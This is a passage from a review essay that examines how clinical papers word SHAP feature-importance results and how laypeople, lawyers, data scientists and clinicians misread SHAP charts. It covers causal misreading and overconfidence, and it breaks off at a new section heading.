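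*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* (Abegaz and Frietze, 2026) has the largest group of patients of the five papers, all starting GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide. *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19* (Jensen, Zargari Marandi and colleagues, 2026) predicts deaths among 2,625 hospital patients in drug trials. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2026) predicts severe disability or death in 254 patients with a brain haemorrhage. The other two papers are *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), on live births after fertility treatment, and *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), on calcium deposits in the coronary arteries.

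| Paper | Reporting the ranking | Interpreting it | Caveat about causes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen and colleagues | Top features "identified as risk factors for 90-day mortality" | "Positive SHAP indicates that the feature increases risk" | None |
| Abegaz and Frietze | Body mass index and weight are "the most influential features" | They are "central determinants of weight improvement" | Predictors are not "causal determinants of treatment response" |
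| Luo and colleagues | Consciousness score, age and others are "core prognostic predictors" | A higher consciousness score "played a protective role" | SHAP "does not infer causality" |
| Fu and colleagues | Woman's age is "the most influential predictor" | Age "exerted a greater impact on patient-specific outcome variability" | "statistical association within the model, not causal effects" |
| Li and colleagues | Age, sex and others are "the most influential predictors" | Age "contributed most strongly to model predictions in this dataset" | "SHAP values explain model behavior rather than causal effects" |

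The COVID-19 sentence is ambiguous. Just before it, Jensen and colleagues correctly define a SHAP value as a contribution to the model's prediction, so "risk" may mean predicted risk. Doctors also use "risk factor" both for causes and for things that merely predict an outcome. *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates at risk* has a clearer definition, in which a positive value means that the feature "increased the predicted value".

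The ambiguity matters because high-flow oxygen is among the top ten features in one of the COVID-19 models. Doctors give it to patients who are already seriously short of oxygen. If its SHAP value is positive, a reader who takes the definition literally would conclude that the treatment raises the risk of death.

Jensen and colleagues also compare the top ten features of two machine-learning models with the statistically significant features in an earlier regression. Five features appear in all three lists, and the researchers call such shared factors the most robust. But a feature can rank in the top ten even if it contributes little to a model's predictions. All three models also use data from patients in the same trials, so a feature can appear in every list just because it is a proxy for severe illness.

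### Caveats and the claims beside them

Abegaz and Frietze use the word "determinants" in both their caveat and their conclusion. In the conclusion, they also call diabetes duration and treatment-related factors "key drivers" of blood sugar control. Someone who reads only the conclusion would miss the caveat.

Abegaz and Frietze's caveat also does not cover a problem with their main result. They counted a patient's weight as improved if the body mass index (BMI) at follow-up was below 30. A patient who starts at 31 can reach that by losing just over 3% of body weight, while one who starts at 45 could lose 30% and still not qualify. So a low starting BMI is bound to predict success. They nevertheless say low starting values are associated with a greater reduction in weight, and suggest that leaner patients may respond better to the drugs. They acknowledge that a meta-analysis of randomised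 trials found greater weight loss in heavier patients.

They tested whether the outcome's definition was driving the result. With starting BMI removed, the model still ranked a patient who improved above one who did not about 90% of the time, compared with 94% before. But they do not report removing body weight, which carries much of the same information. When they changed the outcome to losing at least 5% of body weight, the figure fell to 72%.

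In their brain haemorrhage paper, Luo and colleagues state that SHAP values do not establish causes, but in the same paragraph they use causal wording: a heart rate above 90, a temperature above 37°C and a BMI above 30 "all elevated the risk of poor outcome". They read these thresholds from dependence plots, although only 56 patients in the study had a poor outcome. They also changed a borderline patient's imaging features and saw the predicted risk change. They take this to support the idea that uneven density in the blood clot carries independent information about recovery, but the test shows only how the model's predictions change with its inputs.

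Luo and colleagues call their interpretations "hypothesis-generating", the role Wang and colleagues recommend for SHAP. But Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rule of Thumb* that methods such as SHAP sometimes generate incorrect hypotheses. They propose a method that instead measures how much knowing a feature's value helps to predict the model's output. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, SHAP showed age raising the predicted risk, while their method showed age lowering it, so a researcher would start with opposite hypotheses about age depending on the method.

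In the live-birth paper, Fu and colleagues warn more specifically that the high scores for age and embryo quality are not evidence that changing either would change the chance of a birth. In the next paragraph, they recommend using the SHAP explanation to counsel patients, for example an older woman with high-quality embryos. This is reasonable if the doctor only explains why the predicted chance is high or low. It becomes risky if the patient asks how to improve her chances, because the chart seems to show her how.

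Embryo quality shows how this could go wrong. The five grades combine the quality of the embryos with the number transferred. One high-quality embryo is grade 3 and two are grade 5, so a clinic could raise the grade by transferring a second embryo without improving the first. Fu and colleagues explain this in their methods and warn against reading the grades as a quality scale for single embryos, but in the discussion they describe "each morphological grade improvement" as raising the predicted chance of a live birth.

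The SHAP values would also be hard to use in counselling, because a doctor would have to convert them before explaining them to a patient. The values for age run from +1.99 to −2.72, so they cannot be changes in probability and are presumably in log-odds. On that scale, the average of −1.63 at age 43 divides the predicted odds by about five.

Li and colleagues are the most careful of the five. They repeat the causal caveat in the results, a figure legend, the discussion and the limitations, and they label their biological explanations as hypotheses. But they offer such explanations for most of the leading features. For example, they suggest that pulse, which ranks fourth, may reflect stiff arteries or fitness. In the training data, however, the median pulse was 79 in people with calcium deposits and 80 in those without, not a statistically significant difference. Pulse may be a suppressor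 variable that corrects another feature, such as blood pressure. If so, there would be no direct link between pulse and calcium to explain.

Caveats can also disappear when other researchers cite a result. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier study with using SHAP to reveal a "non-linear dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and heart disease. The phrase implies that the metals cause the disease, and the citing sentence has no caveat. A title can also omit a caveat that appears in the text. The bariatric surgery paper has "determinants" in its title, but its text describes the SHAP patterns as "hypothesis-generating and model-specific".

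### What reporting guidance asks for

Jensen et al., Luo et al., Fu et al. and Li et al. all report following some version of TRIPOD, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. Yet the number of caveats in their papers ranges from zero to four, so authors can evidently follow the checklist and still word SHAP results as they like.

Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, explain why. By their account, the current version for AI, TRIPOD+AI, and a companion tool for judging bias, PROBAST+AI, deal mainly with complete reporting and the risk of bias. They do call for transparent explanation, but do not set out a procedure for checking it. Zhang and colleagues propose three additional checks:

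- Researchers confirm that the explanations make clinical sense and cover both single patients and the whole dataset.
- They repeat the SHAP analysis on 1,000 resampled datasets or with several random seeds, and reject the model if the leading features change rank substantially or reverse direction.
- They compare the leading features with established medical knowledge, ideally using a causal diagram, and reject the model if its explanations rest mainly on features with no plausible mechanism.

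The second check would catch some of the unstable rankings that appear after retraining. The third may do less to prevent causal misreadings, because researchers can easily find a plausible mechanism for a feature that has no effect of its own, as the explanations for pulse suggest. It could also lead them to reject a useful predictor because it has no known mechanism. Zhang and colleagues warn against reading SHAP scores causally, but none of their three checks requires researchers to test whether clinicians read the finished chart correctly.

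## How lay readers, lawyers and data scientists read SHAP outputs

Researchers have tested SHAP and similar explanations on members of the public, medical students, legal experts and data scientists. Some measured comprehension, the share of questions about an explanation that a reader answers correctly. Others recorded only perceived comprehension, or how well readers say they understand. Readers who rate their understanding highly may still answer incorrectly, so high ratings alone do not support a developer's claim that users understand a chart.

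### The QCancer study

QCancer is a regression model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer to help British family doctors decide whom to refer. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) showed its predictions to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant read about four fictional patients and saw each patient's predicted risk of stomach or gullet cancer, with an explanation. One patient was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily, had indigestion and trouble swallowing, and had lost her appetite. Her predicted risk was 31.9%.

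The study tested SHAP against a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Both compared the patient with a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex, so the background data for SHAP was a single row. Occlusion-1 resets one feature to the healthy person's value, leaves the others alone, and measures how far the prediction moves, which a SHAP value does not show. Trouble swallowing had an Occlusion-1 value of 30.8 percentage points for this patient, so the model would have predicted a risk of 1.1% without it. Because the features interact, her six Occlusion-1 values add up to about 108 points, while her SHAP values cannot add up to more than her predicted risk of 31.9%.

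All participants received SHAP explanations as bar charts. Half also received Occlusion-1 explanations as bar charts, while the other half received them as lists of sentences, such as one stating that difficulty swallowing had increased the risk by 30.793%. Rago and colleagues did not write a text version of SHAP because they could not see how to make one that was both faithful to the method and easy to follow.

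Participants first named the most important feature in each explanation. Among the public, 72% got at least three of the four answers right, as did 86% of the students. The task was mainly an attention check, and the researchers excluded five members of the public who got all four wrong.

The test of measured comprehension was harder. On a new page, participants chose the best description of a feature's percentage from four options:

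- the change in predicted risk when the feature's value is reset to the baseline value (correct for Occlusion-1);
- a representative importance, based on different combinations of the other features' values (correct for SHAP);
- the feature's share of the predicted risk;
- the average risk that the model predicts for patients who have that value.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Rago and colleagues report the results as odds, which convert to these shares of correct answers:

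| Readers | SHAP | Occlusion-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 32% | 24% |
| Medical students | 24% | 39% |

Only the students' 39% was reliably better than guessing, and neither group did reliably better with one method than with the other. Most participants could find the longest bar, but few could say what its length meant, even though the page with the explanation had defined the percentages in nearly the same words as the correct option.

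Readers' scores on SHAP may be somewhat too low, because the researchers marked the third option wrong when it is nearly right. A healthy 40-year-old's risk of this cancer is close to zero, so the SHAP values here divide up almost the whole predicted risk. A reader who called each bar a share of that risk had understood a good deal.

Participants also rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10. The averages for perceived comprehension were:

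| Display | Public | Medical students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Both groups felt they understood the text better than the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues conclude that format often matters more than content. The public's ratings support this, since people rated the two charts about equally and the text a point higher. The students' ratings are less clear, because they rated the two versions of Occlusion-1 about equally and may have preferred both to SHAP because of the content. Their preference for the Occlusion-1 chart over the SHAP chart was not statistically significant, but with 69 students the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The study also had no text version of SHAP, so it is unclear whether sentences would have raised SHAP's ratings too.

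Trust ratings were just as mixed. The public trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, and the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the SHAP chart.

With both formats combined, each group felt that it understood Occlusion-1 better than SHAP, but neither group was reliably better at recognising what Occlusion-1 meant than what SHAP meant. The researchers combined the formats in the definition test, so it remains unknown whether the text helped people to understand the numbers or only made them feel that they did.

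### Information that readers add to a chart

A reader can understand everything on a chart and still draw a conclusion it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that used features such as glucose, age and BMI to predict whether someone was at high risk of a chronic disease.

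The four types of explanation did not include SHAP. The closest was a bar chart of overall feature importance, with scores taken from the coefficients of a logistic regression or the splits of a decision tree. The others were a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual (a sentence describing a small change that would turn a high-risk prediction into a low-risk one), and the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree.

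For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One concerned information that the explanation contained, for example that glucose was the most important factor. The other concerned information that it left out, so the correct answer was always "cannot infer". Measured comprehension of what the explanations did contain varied widely:

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | What readers tended to add |
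| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance bars | 68% | Whether a feature raises or lowers risk |
| Map of two features | 85% | That these two features matter most |
| Counterfactual | 53% | That the features mentioned matter most |
| The model itself | 50% | For trees, that the first split is the most important |

Participants did much worse on questions about information the explanation left out. Even with counterfactuals, where they did best, only 39% recognised that they could not infer the answer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options. The share was significantly lower for importance bars and for the map, the two types that people read best and rated as easiest to understand. Perceived comprehension therefore matched how well people read the information shown, but did not indicate whether they would notice what was missing.

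Xuan and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. For the importance bars, participants who wrongly inferred information that the bars did not show were more confident than those who recognised that it was missing. Participants who answered more questions correctly about what the explanations showed were not significantly better at spotting what the explanations left out.

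The link between ease and over-interpretation is weaker than the title suggests, because it rests on four types of explanation. Each type had its own questions, so the statements about missing information may have differed in difficulty. For one set of importance bars, participants judged whether a higher BMI and more insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people know that diabetes is more common in heavier people and could have answered "true" without using the chart.

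Readers of medical papers bring the same kind of knowledge to a SHAP ranking. Mean absolute SHAP, like the importance bars, does not show direction, so a reader who sees age near the top may assume that older patients have a higher predicted risk. That assumption would have been wrong in the kidney-disease simulation by Carriero and colleagues. Xuan and colleagues' result probably carries over to SHAP rankings, but they did not test this. A SHAP chart for one patient does show direction, though a reader may still wrongly assume that the direction is the same for other patients.

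### From single cases to the whole model

An earlier study that did use SHAP examined that last inference. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, asked whether people without technical training overestimate how much they learn about a model from explanations of single cases. They observed 40 participants directly and then ran the study online with 107 crowd workers.

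Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. The shading of each cell showed the SHAP value of that feature for that borrower. The model was a random forest with seven features. The table included no description of how the model behaved in general, so participants had to work this out from the rows.

The researchers were looking for the illusion of explanatory depth, which psychologists first described for everyday devices. Many people think they know how a bicycle works, but lower their estimate of their own knowledge when asked to explain it. Similarly, the lenders thought they understood the model less well after the researchers tested them on it.

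Chromik and colleagues had expected this partly because SHAP hides interactions between features. Someone who has seen a few rows may learn that a bad credit record raises the predicted risk and feel they understand the model, without noticing that the size of the effect depends on other features. Seven features can combine in many more ways than 16 rows can show.

A fall in perceived comprehension shows that people came to doubt their understanding, but it does not measure how well they understood. A hard test could lower the ratings even of readers who had understood the table fairly well. Xuan and colleagues later studied the opposite step, from a model's overall behaviour to a single prediction, and describe their results as complementary. Their study extends the earlier work rather than replicating it, because it used different explanations and questions.

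### Changing inputs that have no effect

Researchers can also measure comprehension by letting people change the inputs and watching what they try. Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, gave 18 people without machine-learning expertise tasks such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000 with as few and as small changes as possible. (The prices come from an old Boston dataset.) They used two displays in turn. One had SHAP charts (a force plot and a bar chart of overall importance) beside boxes for entering new values. The other was an interactive diagram of which features influenced which.

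Both displays used the same model, in which some features affect the price only through others. For example, a district's highway access affects its property tax, which affects the predicted price. Once a user fixes the tax, changing highway access can no longer affect the price by that route. A user who understands this will not change inputs that can no longer affect the price.

With SHAP, participants made an average of 12.7 changes, 5.7 of them to inputs that could not affect the outcome. With the diagram, they made 10.2 changes, 3.0 of them to such inputs. The difference in these wasted changes was statistically significant, but the difference in total changes was not. Perceived comprehension was also better with the diagram, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.3 with SHAP, while trust was about the same.

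The comparison favoured the diagram, which Hoque and Mueller had designed. It blurred the links leading into any feature that the user had fixed, so it nearly showed the right answer, while SHAP charts are not designed to show how features influence one another. The result is still a warning for anyone who puts SHAP charts next to adjustable inputs. People will use the charts to decide what to change, and in this study nearly half of their changes were to inputs that made no difference.

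### Legal experts and written explanations

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions. To do so, they need to understand the decision, and a bank might offer a rejected borrower a SHAP chart as its explanation. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked experts on AI and data protection law whether such charts would be good enough. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews.

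The experts acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser and judged explanations for two rejected loan applicants, one of whom the model had wrongly classed as high-risk. All nine saw a SHAP ranking for the whole model, and eight saw SHAP charts for the individual applicants. Some also saw counterfactual examples or decision rules. They rated how well they understood the decision, from "not at all" to "very well", and commented on each explanation. Nobody tested whether the experts had read the charts correctly, so these answers measure perceived comprehension and legal judgement.

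The experts thought the overall ranking did little to explain a decision, because it contained nothing about the applicant. One wrote that it was impossible to build a coherent case for someone's creditworthiness from it. Another had noticed that a feature's importance to the model does not tell an applicant what to do. This expert suspected the plot was misleading, because moving money from savings to a current account would not really improve the chance of a loan.

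Opinions of the individual SHAP charts ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". Most experts found the charts at least partly helpful for understanding the decision, but two thought the charts could mislead. The experts were evenly divided on whether the charts would let a customer contest a decision effectively. One pointed out that customers would at least know where to ask further questions, and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation. The experts agreed more widely that the charts were inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair.

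That judgement seems right whatever the chart's design, because a SHAP chart can show that a feature such as age contributed to a rejection, but not whether the law allowed the bank to use it. The study included only a few experts, chosen for their expertise, so it shows which objections lawyers raise but cannot show how common they are. State and colleagues do not claim that the results apply generally.

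Several experts suggested that customers would find plain text easier than a plot, which fits the public's preference in the QCancer study. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* had proposed adding narratives to SHAP charts, arguing that even machine-learning experts have trouble interpreting the charts. Language models now make such text easy to produce. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends SHAP values and plots to a GPT model, along with descriptions of the features and the intended reader, to generate a written explanation.

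A test of the package used a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors compared SHAP plots alone, the plots with text from a one-line prompt, and the plots with text from the package. They rated statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend" from 1 to 5. The laypeople's average rose from 1.55 for the plots alone to 2.64 with the one-line prompt's text and 3.28 with the package's text. The doctors' average started higher and rose less.

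The laypeople's best average is only slightly above the middle of the scale, and with five people, one unusual reader can move an average considerably. Dwiyanti and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They did not measure accuracy, so the laypeople may have felt better informed without reading the plots more correctly.

An example in the paper shows how that could happen. For the ranking of all features, the generated text says that high levels of AST, a liver enzyme, might indicate liver damage. This is medically sound, but the ranking shows only that AST has the largest average influence on the model, not whether high levels raise the predicted risk. The text therefore adds the kind of missing information that Xuan and colleagues' participants wrongly filled in themselves. It may well be correct about this model, but a reader couldn't tell which sentences came from the SHAP values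 and which from general knowledge. In early trials, the language model also sometimes confused the baseline with the patient's prediction, so the developers added definitions to the prompt.

### Data scientists

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested whether training in machine learning prevents many of these mistakes. They watched 11 data scientists explore a dataset and a model. Five used SHAP, with a model built from decision trees. The other six used an additive model, whose terms the software can plot directly. All received a short tutorial on their tool.

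The model predicted high incomes from the Adult dataset, the 1994 census records that Okeson and colleagues also used. The researchers had planted several problems in the data and asked questions that gave participants a chance to notice them. The counts below combine both tools:

| Problem | Participants who identified it |
| --- | --- |
| The average age, 38, entered for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
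| Federal employees split among three labels | 1 of 11 |
| Education recorded in two separate features | 3 of 11 |
| Weekly working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 of 11 |

The false ages made the predictions jump at 38, which a plot of age against its SHAP values should reveal. But most participants did not identify the cause when asked about the relationship between age and income. They did far better at recognizing that the data was old, probably because the question asked whether a model trained in 1994 would still work. So the tools were of limited help to people who did not already know what to look for.

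Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available and produced visualisations. Participants tended to favour deploying a model even when they had noticed something suspicious about it. This happened even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense, though less often among more experienced participants.

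This is a problem for SHAP's most defensible use, checking a model for mistakes. A developer can use a ranking to discover that a model relies on a record number only if they stop to ask why that number is there. Okeson and colleagues' interviews, held the same year, suggest that several different rankings can prompt such questions, though they take more time.

### Which errors recur

Overconfidence has the broadest support, because it appeared in different readers under different tests. In Chromik and colleagues' study, lenders lowered their ratings after a test. In Xuan and colleagues' study, participants were most confident about importance bars when they had over-interpreted them. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists trusted plots they could not describe. Each result has a possible alternative explanation, such as a hard test or an answer drawn from general knowledge, but no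 single design flaw would explain all three.

In two studies of SHAP itself, some of the QCancer participants and some of the data scientists misunderstood what the numbers mean. Training evidently does not remove the problem, but the two groups saw different plots and answered different questions, so comparing their scores cannot establish how much training helps.

There is less evidence for the more specific errors. Only Xuan and colleagues showed that readers infer a direction of effect from a ranking, and their ranking did not come from SHAP. The evidence of wasted changes comes from Hoque and Mueller's 18 participants, and only Kaur and colleagues found that participants accepted nonsensical explanations.

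Researchers rarely tested causal misreading directly, although it is the error with the most serious consequences for patients. The QCancer study came closest, because one of its four answer options described a SHAP bar as the change in predicted risk when someone resets the feature. But Rago and colleagues sorted answers only into correct and incorrect, so their results do not show how many readers of the SHAP chart chose that option. The option also concerned only a change to the model's input, so a reader who avoided it could still believe that treating the feature would help the patient.

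## Whether clinicians read SHAP outputs correctly

Practising clinicians know what a raised lactate means, which few of the readers in the studies above would. That knowledge may help them read a SHAP chart, or it may let them answer questions about the chart without reading it. To find out, researchers would have to ask practising clinicians questions with right answers and publish the share answered correctly for each kind of question.

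For the patient in the opening example, whose predicted risk of death is 80%, a test could include these questions:

| What it tests | Question | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest contributor | Which feature moved the prediction most? | High lactate |
| Direction | Did old age raise or lower the predicted risk? | It raised it |
| Baseline | What do the bars count from? | The average prediction, 35% |
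| Changing an input | What would the model predict if the lactate were normal? | The chart does not show this |
| Cause | How much would treating the lactate lower the patient's risk of death? | The chart does not show this |

The last two questions need a "cannot tell from the chart" option, like the questions Xuan and colleagues put to the public. The two-feature model would predict 20% with normal lactate, but a clinician who subtracted the lactate bar would answer 55%.

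The question about direction is too easy, because any doctor could guess that old age raises the risk of death. A better test would use a chart in which old age lowers the predicted risk, as it did in the simulated kidney patients. A clinician who answered from medical knowledge would get it wrong.

Published tests of whether clinicians read SHAP outputs correctly are hard to find. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from healthcare professionals. Medical students are the closest group with published scores. When Rago and colleagues tested a group of them, only about a quarter recognised what the length of a SHAP bar meant.

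### Ten questions after a ten-minute video

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025), a prostate cancer study, tested six practising clinicians with expertise in the disease. The clinicians first watched a ten-minute video that included instructions for reading SHAP bar plots. They then answered four true/false questions and six multiple-choice questions.

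The true/false questions checked whether participants had understood the task, for example that the two plots on each slide belonged to the same patient. Vallon and colleagues published four of the multiple-choice questions, all about an example plot. Two asked for the patient's age and treatment, which a reader could copy from the labels. The other two asked which feature was most important to the model and which features increased the predicted chance of survival. The published questions therefore tested whether readers could identify the largest contributor and the direction of features' contributions, but not whether they understood the baseline, the effect of changing an input, or causes.

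Vallon and colleagues did not publish the scores, so the share of correct answers is unknown for every type of question. They used the questions to make sure the clinicians were ready for the main task. Anyone who made a mistake received a detailed explanation and had to review it before going on.

Even with scores, a test like this would show only what clinicians can do minutes after a lesson, not how they would read a chart on a hospital screen without a lesson or how much they would remember a month later. Without a test before the video, it also could not show how much the video helped. With only six participants, even if all of them had answered a question correctly, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such clinicians who would get it right would reach down to 54%.

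In the main task, the clinicians compared two models that predicted survival ten years after treatment. For nine features, including age, cancer stage and PSA (a blood marker for prostate cancer), the researchers had constrained one model so that a higher value could never raise predicted survival if everything else stayed the same. The other model had no constraints. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw each model's SHAP bar plot of the top five features and chose the plot that seemed to show the better prediction.

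Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. But they chose it more often when the two models' SHAP values were further apart. Each extra unit of distance multiplied the odds by about 1.34. Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart.

The clinicians' choices are weak evidence of whether they read the plots correctly. The constraint concerns how the prediction changes as PSA rises, which a SHAP bar does not show. The unconstrained model can produce a sensible-looking plot for a particular patient, so a clinician could read every bar correctly and still choose that model. Vallon and colleagues nevertheless write that SHAP bar plots "can easily be communicated to clinicians". The unpublished scores might have supported that claim.

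### What clinicians say about the charts

Most studies ask clinicians for their opinions instead of testing whether they read SHAP outputs correctly. Haas and colleagues interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany, for 27 to 43 minutes each. All 15 looked at the same patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a dangerous worsening of heart failure. A prototype explained the prediction with a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule giving the blood values that were enough to produce the prediction. The interviewers briefly explained how to read each one before asking about it.

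Twelve participants ranked SHAP first, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. But seven showed some confusion about the SHAP chart, for example about its units. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion about labels and units. They did not test comprehension afterward, so participants who no longer seemed confused may still have misunderstood the chart.

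Some answers suggest that participants misread the SHAP charts. When the interviewers asked what the explanation conveyed about the prediction's accuracy, nine participants responded positively about SHAP. A SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy, because the software draws the bars the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong.

Four participants also connected the SHAP chart with treatment. One cardiologist would consider it when dosing medication and would investigate problems such as anaemia. Investigating a low haemoglobin level is sensible with or without the chart, but the length of a bar doesn't indicate what dose to give. Participants seemed more aware of the danger of basing treatment on an explanation when they saw the counterfactuals, which showed how the predicted risk would change if haemoglobin rose. One warned that these might lead a colleague to give an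 unnecessary transfusion.

Interviews can reveal a misreading if it affects what people say. The interviewers noticed that six participants mistook the three rows of the counterfactual table for measurements of one patient over time. A mistake about SHAP is easier to miss, because a doctor who wrongly thinks the bars show the effects of treatment can still call the chart clear and helpful.

Haas and colleagues observe that few participants asked for details about what SHAP values mean, and suggest that clinicians may not always need much technical instruction. But some participants may not have asked because they wrongly believed they understood the charts.

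Clinicians elsewhere have found SHAP harder to read. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies of hospital staff, seven of which used SHAP, and concluded that SHAP plots were difficult to interpret. In one of the seven, set in children's intensive care, a participant worried about the "mental gymnastics" of using the display at three in the morning. The German chart may have seemed easier because it had only seven features, all routine blood tests, and came with an explanation.

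The review included only studies that reported qualitative findings, such as those from interviews, so it would have missed a study that consisted only of a test.

In *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) gave 11 Dutch clinicians an information sheet with a SHAP bar plot and asked for their thoughts in 30-minute interviews. They conclude that the simplicity for which importance scores are often praised may also make them hard to believe.

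Unfamiliar features cause a different problem. In interviews published in 2025, 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany discussed a planned tool for detecting cachexia, a wasting syndrome, early in people with lung cancer. The interviewers showed them a SHAP output for an imaginary patient and explained how to read it. The features in the output were scan measurements of fat, muscles such as the gluteus, and organs such as the pancreas.

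Seven clinicians said they were familiar with the features, but many who claimed at least some familiarity knew little more than the names. A doctor in that position may see correctly that the pancreas has the longest bar but not know whether it should. Two clinicians felt able to use the output to judge whether the prediction was valid, ten did not, and one did not comment. The two who did were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans, so the doctors who treat these patients could make the least use of the explanation.

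Before seeing the SHAP output, one clinician took "explanation" to mean advice about which part of the patient's nutrition to replace. Someone who expects advice may well read a long bar as a recommendation.

### Agreement with what clinicians already believe

In the heart failure interviews, the longest bar on the SHAP chart was for NT-proBNP, a blood test for strain on the heart. One cardiologist said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Ten of the 15 participants commented that the chart agreed with their own reasoning. This was partly due to the study's design, since two senior cardiologists had checked the case and its explanations for clinical plausibility before the interviews.

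Agreement also mattered to intensive-care staff in Australia. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses online for 45 to 60 minutes each. They saw a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For each of two patients, it listed the three main factors behind the warning according to each of two explanation methods, labelled only Method 1 and Method 2.

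The two lists disagreed. For the first patient, Method 1 put the vital sign that had triggered the alarm at the top, while Method 2 left it out. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The disagreement did not trouble the participants much as long as the prediction was accurate. One nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", and then examine the patient to find out what was wrong. Twelve of the 14 participants said that they come to trust a tool when it fits how they already think about the patient.

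That attitude is reasonable for an alarm whose only purpose is to bring someone to the bedside. But both warnings in the study were correct, and a nurse on a real ward doesn't know in advance which warnings are correct. The study doesn't show that clinicians who pay little attention to an explanation when the prediction is right could use one to notice a wrong prediction. It also measured their tolerance of disagreement rather than how well they read the lists, because it did not ask them to work out what the lists meant.

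Asking whether a SHAP chart matches medical knowledge is a poor test of whether a clinician has read it correctly, because the clinician can recognise a familiar feature at the top without looking at anything else. A match doesn't reliably show that the chart is right either. With the simulated kidney patients, a doctor would probably have accepted insulin's misleading top ranking, because diabetes damages the kidneys, and rejected the correct finding about old age.

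Clinicians' approval of what a SHAP plot seems to show can hide their difficulty in reading it. In the small study *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians gave their highest average score, 4.60 out of 5, to the fit between the leading features and clinical experience. They gave lower scores for ease of interpretation, 3.60 for the beeswarm plot and 3.80 for the waterfall plot. Two of the five said the beeswarm plot needed more explanation.

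One endocrinologist in the group warned that clinicians without data science training might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. None of the seven ratings could have shown whether the other four made that mistake.

The paper's description of its waterfall plot contains a similar mistake. The model gave one patient a 24% chance of being in remission, compared with a baseline of 38.5%. The text lists "persisting hyperglycemia (A1c = 5.5%)" among the reasons for the lower chance. A1c measures average blood sugar over recent months, and the paper defines remission as a level below 6.5% without medication, so the patient's blood sugar was not high by that standard. The bar showed only that this value lowered the prediction. High blood sugar would plausibly lower the chance of remission, which may be why nobody noticed the error.

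Larger panels that only give ratings have the same weakness. Ten cardiologists and internists in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) gave SHAP's overall plots 4.5 out of 5. In a comment quoted beside the score, a clinician praised the plots for highlighting "the most important risk drivers" without requiring statistical expertise. If the clinician meant causes of heart disease, they misread the plots. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heart rhythms, but this does not show that they understood the reports.

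Some researchers treat experts' agreement with an explanation as validation. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images of blood cells, each with a prediction and an explanation derived from SHAP. Asked whether the explanation matched their own reasoning, they agreed at least somewhat 96.9% of the time on average. This is useful evidence that the model relies on the features experts look for, but it does not show that the staff could read a SHAP plot, because the researchers had already interpreted the SHAP results for them.

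### High ratings alongside wrong predictions

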